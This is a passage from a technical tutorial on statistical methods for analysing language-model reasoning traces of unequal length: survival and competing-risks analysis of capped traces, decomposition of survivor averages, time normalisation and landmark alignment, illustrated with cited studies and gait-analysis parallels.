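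The percentages in the third column are hazards. A hazard is the probability that a trace ends at the next position, given that it is still running. For single tokens, the formula is

$$h(t) = P(N = t \mid N \ge t),$$

where $N$ is the natural length. In practice, few traces end at any one token, so researchers usually compute hazards over intervals of a few hundred tokens.

### Estimating lengths when some traces hit the cap

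The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, estimates the share of traces that run past each token:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{u \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_u}{n_u}\right).$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of traces still running at token $u$ and $d_u$ is the number that end naturally there. A trace that hits the cap counts in $n_u$ up to that point but never in $d_u$.

If all traces have the same cap, the estimate is the share still running, such as 151 of 367 (41%) in the table. The estimator is more useful when caps differ. Suppose 100 traces have a cap of 1,000 tokens and another 100, on the same questions, have a cap of 4,000. In each batch, 40 traces finish by token 1,000. Of the 60 left in the second batch, 30 finish by token 4,000. The estimated share that runs past token 1,000 is 120/200 = 0.60, and the estimated share that runs past token 4,000 is 0.60 × 30/60 = 0.30.

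Two common shortcuts give much lower figures. Dropping all capped traces leaves 110, of which 30 (27%) ran past token 1,000. Treating the cap as the natural length gives 60 of 200 (30%). *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length* (Nagpal, 2025) shows that both shortcuts bias length estimates downward.

The estimator assumes that whether a trace hits the cap at a given token is unrelated to how much longer it would have run. This holds if the researcher sets one cap for all questions in advance, but not if someone interrupts traces that seem stuck, or gives hard questions a higher cap and then pools them with easy ones. A model's context window can cause the same problem, because the prompt and output share it, so long prompts leave less room for reasoning and may also contain harder questions. Estimating a separate curve for each group of similar questions reduces this bias.

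The curve also shows which summaries of length can be estimated. The median is the length at which the curve falls to 0.5, so it can't be estimated if more than half of the traces are still running at the cap. The mean depends on the part of the curve beyond the cap, which nobody has observed. But the area under the curve up to the cap is the average number of tokens used within the cap, called the restricted mean. For the 367 traces in the table, it is about 3,000 tokens.

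*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied these methods to 84,540 runs of a 20-step game. At each step, an agent could take a small reward and end the game, or wait for a larger one. The paper treated agents that waited until the end as censored. The restricted mean was 16.5 steps. The paper also reports a median of 17 steps, but this can't be the median of the overall survival curve, because 82% of agents never took the early reward.

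To compare conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the hazard:

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i \cdot \beta.$$

The model has a separate baseline $\alpha_t$ for each step, and $\beta$ measures how much the conditions in $X_i$ raise or lower the log-odds of ending. The same model works for reasoning traces if each step is an interval of, say, 256 tokens.

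### Correct and incorrect endings as competing events

A trace that ends naturally gives either a correct or an incorrect answer, and each outcome rules out the other. Statisticians call such outcomes competing events. Each has its own cause-specific hazard,

$$h_k(t) = P(N = t,\ J = k \mid N \ge t),$$

where $J$ is 1 for a correct ending and 2 for an incorrect one. The share of traces that have ended in way $k$ by token $t$ is

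$$F_k(t) = \sum_{u \le t} S(u-1)\, h_k(u), \qquad F_1(t) + F_2(t) + S(t) = 1.$$

Suppose 100 traces start. In the first 1,000 tokens, 40 end correctly and 20 incorrectly. Of the 40 still running, 10 end correctly and 20 incorrectly in the next 1,000 tokens. By token 2,000, 50 have ended correctly, 40 incorrectly, and 10 are still running.

Kaplan–Meier gives wrong estimates of how many traces end correctly if incorrect endings are treated as censored. Here it gives 1 − 0.60 × 0.75 = 55% correct, and the reverse gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.50 = 60% incorrect, which add up to 115%. The method treats a censored trace as if it could still end correctly later, which is true of a trace that hit the cap but not of one that has already given a wrong answer.

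Jiang and colleagues built a statistical model on this distinction, called CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning). Their data contain 278,700 responses to 2,787 competition problems, with ten responses from each of ten models to every problem. The cap of 4,096 tokens cut off 3.42% of responses. For question $i$, model $m$ and ending type $k$, CRATER's hazard is

$$h_k(s) = \exp\{x_i \cdot \beta_k + \log s + \alpha_{km}(s)\}, \qquad s = t/C.$$

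The ten numbers in $x_i$ come from the question's text. The function $\alpha_{km}$ is piecewise linear and can change slope at 18 fixed points, and a penalty discourages unnecessary bends. In the likelihood, a finished response contributes the probability of running to its last token multiplied by the hazard of ending there in the observed way. A capped response contributes only the probability of running to the cap.

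In all ten models, the hazard of a correct ending rises early and then declines. The hazard of an incorrect ending varies more, and in five models it eventually exceeds that of a correct one. The models also fail in different ways, as three of them show on the 1,387 problems that Jiang and colleagues held out for evaluation:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hit the cap | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
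| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 578 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 1,229 |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 595 |

If a researcher labelled capped responses as incorrect, 97% of the "incorrect" group for Qwen2.5-7B would be wrong answers, but 83% of the group for Qwen3.5-9B would be unfinished responses. Any difference between the two models' "incorrect" groups in hidden states could then mostly reflect the difference between wrong answers and unfinished responses.

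The overall hazard can fall even when no individual trace becomes less likely to finish. Suppose half of the traces are on easy questions and have a 50% chance of ending in every 1,000 tokens, while the other half are on hard questions and have a 10% chance. The overall hazard is 30% in the first 1,000 tokens, 24% in the next and 19% in the third, because traces on easy questions tend to finish first. CRATER corrects for this only as far as its ten numbers capture difficulty. On the held-out problems, correct endings came earlier than predicted for the easiest questions and later than predicted for the hardest.

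Jiang and colleagues also turned the models' thinking mode off, so their findings may not carry over to long reasoning traces. The observed shares of correct, incorrect and unfinished traces are enough to describe one's own data. A model like CRATER is useful for predicting outcomes on new questions.

With thinking mode on, traces that finish early can differ sharply from the rest. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 grade-school problems and a limit of 512 tokens. Of the 37.4% of traces that finished, 99.0% were correct. For the others, they extracted an answer from the unfinished text where they could, and 31.8% were correct. Under the same limit, only 0.7% of traces from the larger Qwen3.5-27B finished. An average over the traces still running at token 512 would leave out more than a third of the smaller model's traces, nearly all of them correct,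 but almost none of the larger model's.

### Traces that may never end

A higher cap would not let every censored trace finish, because some reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. 56.5% of the traces finished, taking about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of these were correct. The other 43.5% were still running at 10,000 tokens, and only 11.5% of them were correct. The paper cites earlier work showing that models trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model are especially prone to endless loops.

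A high share of capped traces does not by itself show that they are looping. When Zhou and colleagues ran new traces from the 1.5B model with a cap of 16,384 tokens, 44% were still running at token 4,096, but only 11% were still running at the cap. Most of the traces that a 4,096-token cap would have cut off therefore finished.

If some traces never end, the survival curve levels off above zero and the mean natural length is infinite. One warning sign is a curve that stays flat for thousands of tokens before the cap. Researchers can also search the last part of each capped trace for repeated passages. It is best to report loops separately, because a long loop adds many nearly identical hidden states to the late part of a survivor average. If researchers can identify where the repetition starts, they can treat its start as a third competing event.

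### Splitting a change in the survivor average

Write $M(t) = E[x(t) \mid N \ge t]$ for the survivor average of some measurement $x$. Between token $t$ and a later token $t'$, it can change because the remaining traces change or because some traces end. Zhou and colleagues separate the two exactly:

$$M(t') - M(t) = \underbrace{E[x(t') - x(t) \mid N \ge t']}_{\text{change within the remaining traces}} + \underbrace{E[x(t) \mid N \ge t'] - E[x(t) \mid N \ge t]}_{\text{change in which traces remain}}$$

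The proof adds and subtracts $E[x(t) \mid N \ge t']$, the average at the earlier step $t$ over traces still running at the later step $t'$. This average always exists because any trace running at $t'$ was also running at $t$. Zhou and colleagues state the identity for correct answers, but the same proof works for any numerical quantity, including a probe score or a single coordinate of the hidden state. The proof requires no assumption about why traces end.

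The second term, the composition term, can also be written as

$$q\,(m_{\text{stay}} - m_{\text{leave}}),$$

where $q$ is the share of traces running at $t$ that end before $t'$, and the two means are the averages at $t$ of the traces that stay and those that leave. The term is therefore large only if many traces leave and they differ from the rest.

In the earlier example, model A's probe score is always 0.8 on 60 easy questions and 0.4 on 40 hard ones. The easy traces end at token 1,000, so the survivor average falls from 0.64 at token 900 to 0.40 at token 1,500. No trace's score changes, so the first term is 0, and the second is 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.24.

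The table for the 1.5B model gives a real example. At token 2,048, 153 of the 270 running traces would have given a correct answer. In the next 512 tokens, 48 traces ended, 46 of which had been correct at token 2,048. Among the 222 that continued, the number correct rose from 107 to 115, which raised their accuracy by 3.6 points, from 48.2% to 51.8%. But the survivor curve fell by 4.9 points, from 56.7% to 51.8%, because its value at token 2,048 also included the 48 traces that then ended.

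Zhou and colleagues added up these terms over the four intervals from token 2,048 to token 4,096. They repeated the analysis with other models and with OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems. All changes in the table are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model and setting | Survivor average | Within remaining traces | Which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 [+2.1, +14.5] | −16.8 |
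| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 [+12.6, +27.9] | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 [+9.3, +24.1] | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 [+1.8, +16.6] | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 [+1.6, +13.7] | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 [+3.1, +11.8] | −11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 [+5.6, +11.9] | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, tokens 4,096 to 16,384 | −28.6 | +7.9 [−4.4, +21.8] | −36.5 |

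In the first six rows, the survivor average falls even though the remaining traces improve. It rises for Qwen3.5-2B, whose composition term is small. The term can be small if few traces end in this stretch or if those that end are not much more accurate than the rest.

The long run is less conclusive. Its within-trace interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest decline to a large improvement. Still, accuracy over all 367 traces, finished or not, rose from 75.7% with a cap of 4,096 tokens to 80.9% with a cap of 16,384. The model benefited from the extra tokens even though its survivor average fell by 28.6 points.

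The within-trace gain also depends on the starting point. In the 7B model, the remaining traces lost 2.5 points between tokens 1,536 and 2,048, just before the stretch in the table, so including that interval reduces the gain from 20.0 to 17.5 points. A positive total can also hide losses, because it counts the answers that became correct minus those that became wrong. However, when Zhou and colleagues generated new continuations from points where the 1.5B model had a correct answer, accuracy fell by only 3.6 points on average.

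These results depend on the forced answers. Zhou and colleagues closed the thinking block in 160 unfinished traces without supplying the opening of a final answer, and 69% of the traces produced no boxed answer. In the rest, the answers obtained with and without that opening were both correct or both wrong in 85.7% of cases.

In a check that depends less on forcing, they also sorted traces by length and looked at their final answers. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points per 512 tokens in the 1.5B model and by 8.6 in the 7B model. Among traces that ended naturally, it fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 points. Most of the decline came from capped traces, which made up 41% and 37% of the two samples and were all in the longest group.

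### Using the split to compare models

The identity also breaks down the gap between two models' survivor averages. If all traces are running at the first measurement, any later gap equals the initial gap, plus the difference in within-trace changes, plus the difference in composition changes.

Zhou and colleagues' data include both R1-Distill-Qwen models on the same 262 problems. Between tokens 2,048 and 4,096, the survivor average fell by roughly similar amounts in the two models, 6.3 points in the 1.5B model and 4.4 in the 7B model. The remaining traces gained much more in the larger model (20.0 points, compared with 7.3), but its composition term was also more negative (−24.4, compared with −13.5).

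Even this difference is uncertain. The 7B model ran at reduced numerical precision to save memory. When the 1.5B model ran at the same precision, its within-trace gain was 15.0 points, with an interval of 8.4 to 22.1, which overlaps the 7B model's interval.

The spacing of the measurements can also change the result. Suppose 100 traces all score 0.4 at token 1,000. By token 2,000, half have risen to 0.8. Those traces end before token 3,000, while the others stay at 0.4 throughout. The survivor average goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and back to 0.4. Adding the changes over the two intervals gives a within-trace change of +0.2 and a composition change of −0.2. Comparing tokens 1,000 and 3,000 directly gives zero for both, because the only traces present at both points never changed. Both calculations are correct, so a study should report its measurement points.

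Neither term includes what happens between a trace's last measurement and its end. If probe scores jump just before the model stops, measuring every 512 tokens will miss most of the jumps.

A within-trace change in probe score may also be unrelated to the progress of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that a linear readout of the hidden state explained 75% to 92% of the variance in token position. If a probe partly picks up position, its score will drift as the trace gets longer.

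### Following a fixed cohort

A fixed cohort removes composition changes. Zhou and colleagues followed the traces that reached token 4,096, 151 from the 1.5B model and 97 from the 7B model. Overall, accuracy in these cohorts was flat or rising. Over the last 512 tokens, it changed by −0.7 points in the 1.5B model (interval −4.0 to +2.6) and by +2.1 points in the 7B model (interval −1.0 to +6.2).

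The drawback is that the researcher selects traces by their future length. At token 512, nobody knows which traces will still be running at token 4,096. The cohort's curve therefore doesn't describe the traces that a monitoring system would encounter at token 512, and a threshold chosen from it may work poorly on them.

The selection also tends to hide success. Suppose every trace has a score of 0.3 until its last 100 tokens, when the model finds the answer and the score rises to 0.9. The average score of the cohort that reaches token 4,000 will stay close to 0.3 up to that point, because the cohort excludes traces that found the answer and ended earlier.

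Long traces may already differ internally from shorter ones at the start. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, report that a linear probe can estimate how many tokens remain from a model's hidden states. Oladri and colleagues tried to predict whether a trace would finish within 10,000 tokens from hidden states at tokens 50 to 300. Their probes scored between 0.56 and 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5, so the signal in their data was weak. Any hidden-state direction related to future length can make a long cohort differ from the full set of traces at token 1, before any trace has ended.

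Choosing a later endpoint $T$ gives a longer curve but a smaller and more unusual cohort. In the 1.5B data, 270 traces reach token 2,048, 192 reach token 3,072 and 151 reach token 4,096. Plotting a separate curve for each of several endpoints, labelled with its number of traces, helps show how dropout affects the average. If the curves coincide at the token positions they share, the effect is small. If they are far apart, the average over surviving traces will shift as traces end, even if no individual trace changes.

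## Stretching every trace to the same length

The usual way to compare trajectories of unequal length is linear time normalisation, which places token $t$ of a trace with $N$ tokens at position $s = t/N$, the share of the trace completed. This stretches or compresses every trace to the same length, and standard methods for curves then apply.

A given share of a trace rarely falls exactly on a token, so researchers either interpolate or bin. Interpolation takes a weighted average of the two nearest tokens:

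$$\tilde x(s) = (1-\lambda)\,x(k) + \lambda\,x(k+1), \qquad k = \lfloor sN \rfloor,\quad \lambda = sN - k,$$

where $\lfloor sN \rfloor$ is $sN$ rounded down. For example, 33% of a 1,250-token trace is token 412.5, so the new value is the average of the scores at tokens 412 and 413. Binning divides the trace into a fixed number of equal intervals and averages all the scores in each. Interpolating a 4,000-token trace at 101 points uses at most 202 of its tokens and ignores the rest. Binning uses all of them, but it smooths long traces more than short ones.

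### Two studies that stretch their curves

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* found a late difference between correct and incorrect traces in interpolated data. At every token and layer, the study measures how far the hidden state moves from the previous token and from the layer below. It interpolates these distances to a common length and subtracts the average over incorrect responses from the average over correct ones, which gives a heatmap of relative position against layer. The late difference appears in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, where correct responses mostly have larger movements. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, shows little difference anywhere.

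From these observations, the study builds a score called StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition). It averages the token-to-token movement over the whole response, with more weight on the layers that change the state most:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=2}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_l(t)\,\lVert h_l(t)-h_l(t-1)\rVert, \qquad W_l(t) = \frac{e^{\lVert h_l(t)-h_{l-1}(t)\rVert}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{\lVert h_k(t)-h_{k-1}(t)\rVert}}.$$

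Here $h_l(t)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and token $t$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole response, including the final answer. The score itself can be computed without stretching the traces.

Response length predicts correctness about as well as StALT does. The table shows how often each measure ranks a correct response above an incorrect one on MATH-500. Guessing would score 0.5. The length measure ranks shorter responses higher.

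| Model | StALT | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 |

StALT still predicted correctness within groups of Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 responses that had similar lengths, which is evidence that the score doesn't merely measure length. This check doesn't support the heatmaps, which come from a different model and different problems. The heatmaps are also meant to show where in the response the two groups they compare differ, and testing that would require redrawing them within each length group.

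In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) divided each trace into 50 equal bins and averaged their measurements within each bin. They had language models write pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, and took the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets as a direction for that concept. They then measured how closely Qwen3-8B's hidden states pointed along such directions while the model worked on the 500 MATH-500 problems and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. On two directions related to uncertainty, correct and incorrect traces started at similar levels. The correct traces then stayed lower on uncertainty and shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while the incorrect ones showed no comparable shift.

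Both studies therefore report a late difference that unequal trace lengths could help to explain.

### Events that come at the same token

Suppose the model spends the first 200 tokens of every trace restating the problem, with a probe score of 0.2. The score then jumps to 0.8 and stays there. In traces of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the jump comes at 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the trace. The average of the four stretched curves is:

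| Position | 0–5% | 5–10% | 10–20% | 20–40% | 40–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

With more traces of varied lengths, these stairs would blend into a smooth slope. A reader would conclude that the score climbs gradually over the first 40% of a trace, but no trace does this. The spread is misleading too. At 15%, two traces score 0.2 and two score 0.8, although all four have the same score at every token they share.

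Short peaks can almost vanish from the average curve. If each trace instead had a 100-token peak centred on token 200, the peaks would cover 30–50%, 15–25%, 7.5–12.5% and 3.75–6.25% of the four traces. These ranges don't overlap, so the average curve would have four low bumps, each a quarter as high as the real peak. Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) give a real example from chemistry. The spectra of 40 wines have much the same shape, but acidity shifts their peaks sideways, so the average spectrum looks quite unlike any of them.

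### Slopes and noise that depend on length

Stretching multiplies every slope by the length of the trace:

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = N\,\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

Suppose a measure of uncertainty rises by 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in every trace, and that correct traces take 1,000 tokens and incorrect ones 4,000. The stretched curves start together and separate steadily to a gap of 0.15. Scherbakov and colleagues' curves also start close together and then separate, so a slow drift of this kind could account for part of the gap, but not for the sharp shift near the end of the correct traces.

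The effect on curvature is even larger, because curvature grows with the square of $N$. Computing rates per token before stretching them solves this problem. The StALT heatmaps are built this way, starting from distances between neighbouring tokens. If the study had first interpolated the hidden states at 101 points and then measured the distances between consecutive points, those points would have been 5 tokens apart in a 500-token response and 40 tokens apart in a 4,000-token one.

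Binning also makes the amount of noise depend on length. With 50 bins, a 500-token trace has 10 tokens per bin and a 4,000-token trace has 80. If the noise is independent from token to token with standard deviation $\sigma$, its standard deviation in a bin is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.32\,\sigma \quad\text{for the short trace and}\quad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{80}} = 0.11\,\sigma \quad\text{for the long one,}$$

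which is a ratio of 2.8. Scores at neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other, which makes the ratio smaller in practice.

This biases anything that depends on the extremes of single curves, though not the average curve. If the true score is constant and the noise is normally distributed with $\sigma = 0.3$, the highest of the 50 bins will lie about 0.21 above the true score in the short trace and 0.08 above it in the long one. Short traces would therefore seem to have higher peaks, whereas with unbinned scores the longer traces would. Averaging the same number of tokens around each position, say 10, smooths every trace equally.

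Standardisation can also give longer traces more weight. Scherbakov and colleagues standardised their readings using the mean and standard deviation over all reasoning tokens in a benchmark, so a 4,000-token trace counted eight times as much as a 500-token one. This doesn't distort their comparison of correct and incorrect traces, because both curves are shifted and rescaled by the same amounts, but it does place zero on their plot closer to the typical level of long traces.

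### Positions that depend on the ending

When traces are stretched to the same length, the position of each step depends on how many tokens come after it. If one model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and another writes the same solution and then checks it for 1,000 more, the solution ends at 100% of the first trace and 50% of the second.

This matters most for claims about early prediction. On MATH-500, StALT's ranking accuracy for Qwen3-4B was 0.63 when computed from the first 25% of each response, 0.67 from the first half and 0.69 from the whole response. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* describes this as promising for monitoring models as they write. But the first 25% is 125 tokens of a 500-token response and 1,000 tokens of a 4,000-token one, so a monitoring system would need the final length to determine when to compute the score.

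The cut can also leak information about length into the score. Suppose the hidden state moves by 20 units per token during the first 50 tokens of every response and by 10 units per token after that. Over the first 25%, the average movement per token is 14 units in a 500-token response and 10.5 in a 4,000-token one. Shorter responses, which are more often correct, would get higher scores even though all responses move by the same amount at any given token position. A fair test of early prediction uses a fixed number of tokens, such as the first 500, and reports how many responses had already ended by then.

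### Traces that ended early or never finished

A stretched axis has the same number of traces at every point, so it hides the differences in length that remain in the data. Among the 367 traces that Zhou and colleagues generated with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the halfway point comes before token 512 in the nine shortest and at token 2,048 or later in the 151 that were still running at the cap. An average at 50% would combine all of these. Printing each group's median token number under the 25%, 50% and 75% marks would at least show readers which parts of the traces they are comparing.

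In their plots of coding agents, Scherbakov and colleagues don't stretch the traces. They count turns from the agent's first test run and average over the episodes that reach each turn, omitting turns that fewer than eight episodes reach. With 64 episodes per model, the last points may come from only an eighth of them, so the plots have the usual problem of survivor averages.

A more basic problem is that stretching a capped trace by its recorded length puts the last recorded token at 100%, even if the model hadn't finished. If the cap stopped the model at token 4,096 but it would have gone on to token 16,384, the point plotted at 100% is only 25% of the way through the full trace.

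Scherbakov and colleagues classified 571 traces as correct and 127 as incorrect. In 63 of the incorrect traces, the model never closed its thinking block or gave a final answer. If the late shift towards confidence comes from reaching a conclusion, these traces would lack it whatever the quality of their reasoning. But if the other 64 had shifted as the correct traces did, the average for the incorrect group would still show about half the shift, provided that unfinished traces were equally common in both benchmarks. The published curve shows no comparable shift, so the unfinished traces probably don't explain the whole difference. A separate curve for the 64 finished traces would show how much of the difference is due to the unfinished ones.

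The StALT heatmaps may have the same problem. They cover the whole response, and a response that reaches the study's cap of 16,384 tokens may have no final answer. Part of the difference near 100% could then arise because some responses end with an answer and others stop in the middle of the reasoning. Leaving out the answer hardly changed the results for the StALT score on MATH-500, but missing answers could still affect the last few percent of a heatmap.

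It is safer to leave capped traces out of a stretched plot, report how many there were, and plot them separately by number of tokens from the start of the trace. If they make up a large share of one group, raising the cap is better still.

### Padding and cutting

Researchers can also give all curves the same length without changing the time scale, by filling in the missing part or cutting off the excess. Take four traces of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, in which the score is 0.3 until the last 100 tokens and 0.9 from then on. The methods give these averages:

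| Method | Token 300 | Token 1,500 | Token 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over traces still running | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fill with zeros | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Repeat the last value | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Cut to the shortest trace | 0.30 | No value | No value |

Filling with zeros multiplies the average over traces still running by the share of traces that remain, so the curve falls as traces end. For an estimate of correctness, a zero also means that the answer is certainly wrong, while a finished trace usually suggests the opposite. If the measurements are centred, zero is the overall average, and the padded curve drifts towards it. Software that processes several traces at once often adds padding tokens too, and the hidden states at those positions have to be removed before averaging.

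Repeating the last value has the opposite effect in this example, raising the average as more traces contribute their final score of 0.9, even though the scores of unfinished traces have not changed. The padded stretch is also flat, so any measure of movement or variability will be too low for short traces. Repetition is reasonable only for quantities that keep their value after the trace ends, such as whether the model's answer is correct. For a capped trace, the repeated value is a score from the middle of the reasoning.

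Cutting every trace to the length of the shortest adds no invented values and keeps the same traces in the average at every token. The average is correct for the tokens it covers, but in the example it covers only 2,000 of the 7,500 recorded. It also includes the ending of only the shortest trace, so researchers can't compare how traces end. If the model answers one question in 60 tokens, the comparison covers only the first 60 tokens of every trace. Researchers can keep one short trace from setting the limit by choosing in advance a cut-off that nearly all traces reach, and reporting how many traces they left out.

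### What gait research shows

Researchers who study walking have long stretched their data in the same way. They divide a recording into gait cycles, from one heel strike to the next by the same foot, and express time as a percentage of the cycle. Gait is much easier to handle this way than reasoning, because each cycle contains the same events in the same order and researchers can exclude irregular cycles. *Gait assessment using a 2D video-based pose estimation app*, for instance, kept only steady walking, without starts and stops, before resampling each cycle to 101 points.

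Even here, stretching leaves events misaligned. Helwig, Hong and colleagues (2011), in *Methods to temporally align gait cycle data*, analysed ten healthy men walking on a treadmill, with and without a brace that kept the right knee from bending. After stretching, normal cycles differed little from the average normal cycle. But the brace shortened three phases before the right leg's swing by about 3%, 2% and 2% of the cycle, so the swing began about 7% of the cycle earlier. In that part of the cycle, comparing the two conditions at equal percentages matches a braced leg that is already swinging with a normal leg that is not.

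Helwig and colleagues warn that such misalignment inflates the variation at each point and broadens and flattens the peaks of the average curve. *Managing variability in the summary and comparison of gait data* adds that important features can cancel out altogether. Resampling can also hide differences in timing. In *Clinical Gait Analysis*, reducing each cycle to 51 points slightly altered the signals and tended to shrink the time lags between them.

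Timing differences can also mislead statistical tests. Pataky, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously assessing amplitude and temporal effects in biomechanical trajectories*, simulated two groups of single-peaked curves and tested for a difference between them at any point on the stretched axis. In one simulation, the groups' true peak heights were 20 and 25, but the peaks came at scattered times, and the test found no significant difference. In another, both groups had peaks of height 20, centred at about 55% of the axis in one group and 50% in the other. The test found a significant difference from about 30% to 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for a difference in height.

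The same thing happens with real walking data. Honert and Pataky (2021), in *Timing of gait events affects whole trajectory analyses*, compared two walking speeds in ten people. They divided and aligned the data by each of 40 repeatable events and counted how often tests along the whole curve were significant. Changing speed shifted the timing of events, which affected the results for single walkers and for the group. They recommend running the test under several alignments to find out whether a difference is in timing or size.

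Helwig and colleagues recommend stretching each phase separately. The researcher marks events that occur in every cycle, lines them up, and stretches only the parts between them. How far each event had to move is then a separate result, alongside the differences in height. This method requires events that occur in every reasoning trace, but one trace may skip a step that another repeats five times. Nonlinear warping, which bends the time scale to match the shapes of curves, does not need marked events but has other problems.

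### When stretching is the right choice

Stretching suits traces whose stages take up roughly fixed shares of the whole, so that a trace twice as long has an opening twice as long. One can check this by sorting finished traces into three or four groups by length and plotting a stretched curve for each group. If the curves coincide, the stretched scale fits. If the model always spends 200 tokens on the opening, a jump at the end of the opening will appear at a smaller percentage in the longer groups. One should check correct and incorrect traces separately, because the mix of outcomes also changes with length.

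Stretching also does little harm when traces have similar lengths. If all traces are within 10% of 1,000 tokens, an event at token 400 falls between 36% and 44% of the way along the stretched axis. Few sets of reasoning traces are that uniform in length, but certain parts of the traces may be, such as the final check of an answer.

Finally, some questions are about proportions, such as whether a model does most of its backtracking in the second half of its traces. These questions require a relative axis whatever the trace lengths, and a difference in timing is part of the answer. The conclusion has to be about shares of a trace, not numbers of tokens.

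## Aligning traces at steps, events and endings

Linear stretching lines up only the first and last tokens of each trace. If traces share other recognisable points, which statisticians call landmarks, researchers can line those up too. In a reasoning trace, a landmark may be a written marker such as "Step 3", the first appearance of the answer, a backtrack (where the model gives up an approach), or the natural ending.

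### The landmark map

Kneip and Gasser set out the statistics of landmark registration in 1992. The simplest version stretches each piece between two neighbouring landmarks separately, as Helwig and colleagues recommend for gait cycles. Suppose trace $i$ has landmarks at tokens $\tau_{i1} < \dots < \tau_{iM}$, with $\tau_{i0} = 0$ at the start and $\tau_{i,M+1} = N_i$ at the end. The researcher chooses common positions $0 = s_0 < s_1 < \dots < s_{M+1} = 1$ for them. The warping function, which maps the trace's own time scale onto the common one, is then

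$$g_i(t) = s_m + (s_{m+1} - s_m)\,\frac{t - \tau_{im}}{\tau_{i,m+1} - \tau_{im}}, \qquad \tau_{im} \le t \le \tau_{i,m+1}.$$

Two traces might each have one landmark, the first appearance of the answer. If it comes at token 400 of 1,000 in trace 1 (40% of the way through) and at token 2,400 of 3,000 in trace 2 (80%), the average, 60%, can serve as the common position.

| Point in the trace | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Common position |
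|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Halfway to the answer | 200 | 1,200 | 30% |
| Answer first appears | 400 | 2,400 | 60% |
| Halfway from the answer to the end | 700 | 2,700 | 80% |
| End | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100% |

If the probe score jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 when the answer appears, linear stretching gives an average of 0.55 between 40% and 80%, a value neither trace has. With the landmark map, the average jumps once, from 0.3 to 0.8, at 60%.

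The map removes the difference in timing, so researchers should report the original landmark positions in the results. Here, trace 2 needed 2,000 more tokens than trace 1 to reach the answer, but both traces ran for another 600 tokens afterwards. Stretching still causes its usual problems within each piece. For example, before the answer, one percentage point covers about 7 tokens of trace 1 and 40 of trace 2. When comparing two groups, researchers should use the same common positions for both, or the timing difference will reappear as a difference between the average curves.

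### Numbered steps

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) told three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to begin each step with "Step" and its number. They recorded the hidden state at the token just before each marker, when the model has finished the previous step. They trained linear probes to separate the states before one step from those before all the others. For step 1, accuracy was above 0.99 at every layer, but this case is easy because the state comes right after the prompt, before any reasoning. In the base and instruction-tuned versions, the probes for steps 3 to 5 were also nearly perfect, but only at deeper layers.

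The instruction-tuned model wrote "Step X:" in 64.5% of its responses to grade-school problems even without formatting instructions, so the format is not just a product of the prompt. On these free-form responses, the original probes reached accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93 at their best layers. The lower end of this range is weak evidence, because a trace has only four or five steps and a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 80% of the time. Step number also increases with token position, which Zhou and colleagues could read from hidden states with a linear model. The probes may therefore partly detect how far along the text is, regardless of what the model has worked out.

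Sun and colleagues compared correct and incorrect traces by measuring how far the final-layer state moves between markers. They counted early steps from the start and late steps from the end so that they could compare traces with different numbers of steps.

| Transition | Distance in correct traces | Distance in incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
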